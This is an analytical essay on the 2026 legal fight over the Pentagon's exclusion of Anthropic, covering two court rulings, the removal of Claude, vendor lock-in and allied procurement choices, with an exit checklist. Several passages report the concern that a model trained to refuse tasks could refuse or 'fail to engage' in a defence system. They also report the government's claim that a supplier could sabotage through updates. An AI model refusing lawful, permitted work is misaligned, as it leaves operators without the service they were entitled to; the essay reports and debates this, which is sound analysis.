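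A contractor has to remove Anthropic's products only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The ban then covers anything the contractor uses "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review asks whether that includes a company-wide accounting tool that runs on Claude, and expects some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely because of this uncertainty.

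The bans affected more business than their wording covered. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no connection to the Pentagon. Anthropic told the California court that if all the bans took effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. The government did not rebut Anthropic's estimate.

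### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under section 3252 on 27 August. She read the law as covering covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, but Anthropic had openly stated which contract terms it would accept. Michael had claimed in his memo that the company's restrictive terms amounted to an "operational veto", which met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Government lawyers added that Anthropic might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way, because it had criticised the Pentagon in public and one of its employees had once questioned a use of Claude.

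Lin found nothing to support that conclusion. She reasoned that many software companies could slip something harmful into an update if they wanted to, so Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public. If that made a company an adversary, a defence secretary could exclude any supplier he found too difficult.

The Pentagon also broke its own procedure. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He dated his four-page memo 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth announced the outcome. Hegseth then told Congress that no milder measure would work, but he did not discuss any.

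Lin's finding of retaliation rests on the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway, but its own documents made that difficult. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in a post, and Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in a memo as one of the reasons its risk had grown.

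On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email is strong evidence that Michael did not expect Anthropic to sabotage the military. It is weaker evidence of retaliation, because the Pentagon could also have been using the designation as leverage to get its contract term. Lin thought the government might have been willing to make a quiet deal after publicly punishing the company.

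### The appeals court's ruling

The challenge to the other designation went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI during a war. It also asked both sides how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

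On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. Its main steps were:

1. To "manipulate" a product can simply mean to arrange, operate or control it. A company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating its design and operation.
2. Section 4713 applies to "any person" and concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, so a good motive is no defence.
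3. The Pentagon had reason to expect trouble. Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed a particular overseas operation.
4. Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of every system that used Claude.
5. The Pentagon failed to give Anthropic the notice that the law requires before a designation, but earlier notice would not have changed the decision.
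6. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, rather than because of its views on AI safety.

The main concern in the opinion is that Claude could fail in combat. According to MeriTalk, Katsas wrote that Anthropic "was willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

The two incidents give that worry little support. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved only the commercial version of Claude. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says Anthropic asserted that the overseas operation would break the terms of use. But the evidence before Lin was only that an unnamed executive had questioned the operation in a conversation with another vendor, and that Amodei told the Pentagon before the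 bans that the company had no objection.

But the worry does not depend on these incidents. Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests, and a refusal while missiles are approaching could kill people. The Pentagon's tests might miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. The same is true, however, of OpenAI, Google and every other company that trains a model to refuse anything, so the majority's reasoning would let the Pentagon exclude any of them.

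#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson relied on an old rule for reading laws, under which a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the words before it. For example, a sign that bans "knives, guns and other items" from an aircraft does not ban paperbacks. In section 4713, the words "otherwise manipulate" follow "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so she would limit them to deliberate subversion or deception. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

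The text gives each side some support. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law says "an adversary", and it put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs. Both choices favour the majority. But if "manipulate" covers any control over how a product works, the more specific words before it add very little, and Congress presumably included them for a reason.

The practical consequences favour Henderson. The National Law Review points out that an online software company can cut off a customer who does not pay, and that an app developer can change its product with an update. Under the ruling, the government could treat either ability as a supply-chain risk. It might not use such a broad power against ordinary suppliers, but they would have to rely on its restraint. The ruling may also give AI companies a reason to train military models to refuse less often, even when a request is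 plainly unlawful.

#### Where the rulings conflict

The two rulings are compatible on what the statutes mean. As Steptoe notes, the D.C. Circuit did not dispute that section 3252 requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none. The rulings conflict on retaliation, because the judges drew opposite conclusions from the same events about why the Pentagon acted.

The majority has a point about the timing. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to a contract term. Anthropic had also campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but it explains much less well why Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. If a company that sells boots to the Army uses Claude for its advertising, that use has no effect on whether a weapon fires.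 Both motives were probably present, and the desire to punish Anthropic best explains the parts of the ban that did nothing for military systems.

The best argument for the Pentagon is about its dependence on suppliers. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeals case. The institute's Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that it cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good reason to end a contract, and nobody disputed that the Pentagon could do that.

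Government lawyers argued in California that the government also needed to be able to restrict subcontractors, since Claude could otherwise come back inside software from Palantir or another company. Lin answered that Michael had never mentioned this problem in his memo, and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has banned.

#### The request for a rehearing

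Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, either with the same three judges or with the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. The company also argues that Hegseth bypassed its right to respond first, that the decision conflicts with the court's earlier rulings on fair procedure, and that the majority ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

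According to Foretek, the government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. That is hard to accept, because the ruling may apply to most software companies that sell to the government. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The prediction is plausible but uncertain, because three cases in which the court stepped in do not show how often it declines to.

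Until the court decides, the ban stands, and contractors should treat it as an active requirement, as a National Law Review article advises.

### Removing Claude

In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered components to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems and networks "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most. They also had to write the ban into current and future contracts. The California court dates the order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the appeals court's opinion, dates it to 6 March.

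Central Command kept using Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's post. Yet Hegseth's formal determination cited an "urgent national security interest" in acting immediately, and calling a product an urgent danger while relying on it in a bombing campaign is awkward. The most reasonable defence is that taking a working tool away from commanders during a war could be more dangerous than leaving it in place for a few months. Government lawyers also later argued that the threat lay in future updates, so the version already in service could have been safe enough to keep. But in that case the Pentagon could have refused updates and given Anthropic time to respond before designating it.

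Anthropic had to keep supplying a customer that had just banned it. In his post, Trump warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. The threat was probably unnecessary, since Amodei had already offered that help, and another company might have responded to it by doing only what the law required.

#### Why removal takes months

An office worker who dislikes one chatbot can open another in the next browser tab. Replacing a model inside a larger military system takes much longer, because the ministry has to:

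- find every place where the model runs, including inside contractors' products
- get a replacement approved for the same classified network
- rewrite the instructions and software links that staff had tuned to the old model
- test the whole system again, since the new model will make different mistakes
- retrain the people who check its output
- run both models side by side until the new one has proved itself.

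Finding where a model has been used may be hard. Some contractors sell the government products that contain Claude, while others only used it to help write their software. Removing Claude from a program that calls it while running is a clear task, but it is much less clear what a contractor should do about code that Claude wrote two years ago and an engineer has since edited. That code no longer depends on Anthropic, so rewriting it would cost a lot and probably make nothing safer.

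Suppose finding a replacement model takes 30 days, adapting the system 60, security approval 60, and running both models side by side 30. That uses up all 180 days of a six-month deadline even if nothing goes wrong. Approval alone can take longer. Grok reached the Pentagon's unclassified portal 231 days after Hegseth announced it. A ministry that starts looking for a replacement on the day it breaks with its supplier could therefore easily miss the deadline.

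The Pentagon came fairly close to meeting its own 180-day deadline, which ended at the start of September. Mondaq gives 30 September as the date for ending all activities that involved Anthropic. According to Michael, only about a tenth of classified work still had to move in September, and it was due to move by October. This suggests that a large organisation can replace a frontier model in about half a year if it has other suppliers and its leaders insist, but it doesn't show whether the replacements do the work as well.

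### Whether eight suppliers give a real choice

Vendor lock-in is dependence on one supplier that makes leaving slow or costly. The Pentagon experienced it in February 2026, when Claude was the only model on its classified systems. The Pentagon presented its 1 May agreements with other companies as a way to prevent a repeat.

Only some of the eight companies with agreements offer an alternative to Claude. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which makes Grok through xAI, offer frontier models. Reflection develops open models, and NVIDIA is mainly a chip maker, though it publishes models too. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle matter mostly for their computers. A commander who needs the best available model for a difficult task therefore has perhaps three or four suppliers to choose from, which is still far better than having one.

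Having several suppliers protects a ministry only if they are unlikely to fail together. If each of three suppliers has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, and these chances are independent, all three will become unavailable in the same year about once in 8,000 years. But if there is also a 2% chance each year of an event that removes all three at once, the risk is at least 2%, or at least 160 times as high. Such an event could be a security flaw in a cloud service they share, a shortage of NVIDIA's chips or, if all the models reach soldiers through Maven, a dispute with Palantir.

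Hegseth's January memo requires every supplier to accept any lawful use, so the companies compete on quality, price and speed but not on which uses they allow. The Pentagon can therefore switch models in an emergency without checking what each company permits. But a single political or legal change could cause problems with all the suppliers at once. If staff at several companies objected to how their models were used in the same war, the Pentagon could face several revolts at the same time, because none of its contracts would rule out that use.

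Identical terms across suppliers matter more to people outside the Pentagon. When one company refuses to support surveillance and another accepts, the refusal changes who gets the contract but not whether the surveillance happens. The companies know this, which gives them less reason to refuse. A refusal can still delay a project, draw attention to it and raise its cost, as Anthropic's did.

The Pentagon could have kept Claude for work that its two exceptions did not affect, such as translation or software repair, and used other models for the rest. It would then have kept a supplier that Pentagon officials praised. The majority in the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over reviewing Claude's uses one by one. His preference is understandable in a war, when people don't want to check a list before using a tool. In peacetime, a ministry with several suppliers could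 easily assign them different jobs, and would lose less if one left.

### When the supplier withdraws

A supplier can also withdraw service. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Israel's military intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's standard terms forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

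Smith said Microsoft had not read the customer's data. The company relied on its own business records, which supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had a rule and could enforce it, but it acted only after journalists identified what to investigate.

Microsoft's withdrawal probably had little effect on the surveillance. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted. Stored files are fairly easy to copy to another company's machines, but a system built around one model's behaviour is harder to move, so a similar withdrawal by an AI developer would do more damage, at least for some months.

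Microsoft and a defence ministry could describe the company's decision very differently, and both would be accurate. Microsoft enforced a published rule that applies to all its customers, left other services running, including cybersecurity, and did not try to direct any operation. A defence ministry would notice that a foreign company had judged an intelligence programme in wartime, using a newspaper's account and its own billing data, and had switched off services 50 days after the first report. A ministry that plans to do something its supplier's terms forbid should expect to lose the service eventually, even if nobody notices for a long time.

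A supplier can also withdraw only some of its services, as Microsoft did when it ended particular services to one unit. The Pentagon, by contrast, removed all of Anthropic's products from every office. A contract can provide for partial withdrawal by listing which services each side may suspend, for what reasons and after how much notice.

### Depending on foreign companies

A government that buys from a foreign company also depends on that company's government. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers worldwide. By then, France, Britain and NATO had chosen different ways to handle that kind of risk.

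| Buyer | What it chose | Main advantage | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | A framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris-based model developer | No foreign government can order Mistral to stop | American chips, and one much smaller company |
| Britain | Software from Palantir and cloud services from Google | Mature products that American forces also use | American companies and US policy |
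| NATO | Its own version of Palantir's Maven | One system for the alliance's command, bought in six months | An American integrator |

France's armed forces ministry announced its agreement with Mistral in January 2026. The ministry's AI agency manages the agreement, and the models run on infrastructure under French control. Mistral also publishes the weights of some of its models, so the French military could keep running those even if the company failed or changed hands. But Mistral's best models have generally been weaker than the leading American ones. That may hardly matter for summarising documents in French, but it could matter a great deal for finding flaws in software, where each new frontier model has been much better than the last. France also still depends on the United States because Mistral trains its models on American chips, though a chip that France already owns is much harder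 to switch off than an online service.

Britain accepted more dependence in return for better products and investment. In September 2025 its defence ministry announced a partnership with Palantir worth up to £750 million to the company over five years, and Palantir promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in the country. The same month, Google announced a £400 million contract to supply the ministry with a cloud service that keeps its data in Britain. Storing the data there protects it from some foreign demands and keeps it available in a dispute, but does not guarantee updates or repairs, which still come from an American company.

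The British approach makes sense if the alliance with the United States holds. British forces usually expect to fight beside American ones, and shared software makes that easier. A serious quarrel between the two governments would also cause Britain much larger problems than the loss of Palantir, because Britain depends on the United States for parts of its nuclear deterrent. But British users can lose access without a serious quarrel, as they did under the June order, which was not aimed at Britain.

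NATO's procurement agency completed its purchase of Maven in March 2025, six months after setting out its requirements, which is very fast for an alliance of 32 countries. A common system helps officers from different members see the same picture of a battle, but it also gives every member the same point of failure, and their relationships with Washington differ. The Pentagon's ban on Claude forced Palantir to replace a model in the American version of Maven. A similar American decision in the future could also change the software that allies use, without giving them any say.

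A fallback model on the ministry's own machines is sensible insurance, and its value is fairly easy to estimate. In an invented example, losing the main tool for six months would cost a ministry £50 million in delays and extra staff, and maintaining a fallback would cost £2 million a year. If the fallback could do all of the work, it would be worth having whenever the yearly chance of losing the main tool is above 4%. If it could do only half, the chance would have to be above 8%. After 2026, a ministry outside the United States that relies on a single American model could reasonably put its risk in that range. If the tool protects lives, a much smaller risk would justify the cost.

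### An exit checklist

A ministry can do most of this work before it signs, when the supplier still wants the contract:

- *List every use.* Record each system that calls on the model, including those of contractors and subcontractors, and update the list when anyone adds a new one.
- *Agree how the relationship ends.* Set the notice period, the price of services during the transition and the help the supplier must give. The Pentagon had a willing supplier in March 2026, but another ministry may not.
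- *Keep the tested version.* Secure the right to run the current model until the replacement is ready, even if the supplier stops sending updates.
- *Own what makes the model useful.* Store prompts, logs, hidden test questions and links to other software in a form that a different model can use.
- *Keep a second supplier approved at the same classification level.* Approval can take longer than the whole transition period, and a model that staff may use only for unclassified work cannot replace one that handles secrets.
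- *Look for shared weaknesses.* Check whether the main supplier and the backup rely on the same cloud, chips, integrator or foreign government.
- *Practise.* Move one unit to the backup for a week each year, and measure how much slower it works and how many more mistakes it makes.
- *Settle what happens to the data.* Say who deletes which copies and by when, and get the ministry's files out before either side announces a break.
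- *Prefer a partial exit.* Decide which services the ministry could keep if the two sides fell out over only one use.
- *Write down the reasons first.* If the ministry wants to exclude a company as a danger rather than simply stop buying from it, someone outside the negotiation should assess the risk and consider milder measures before any minister announces the result.
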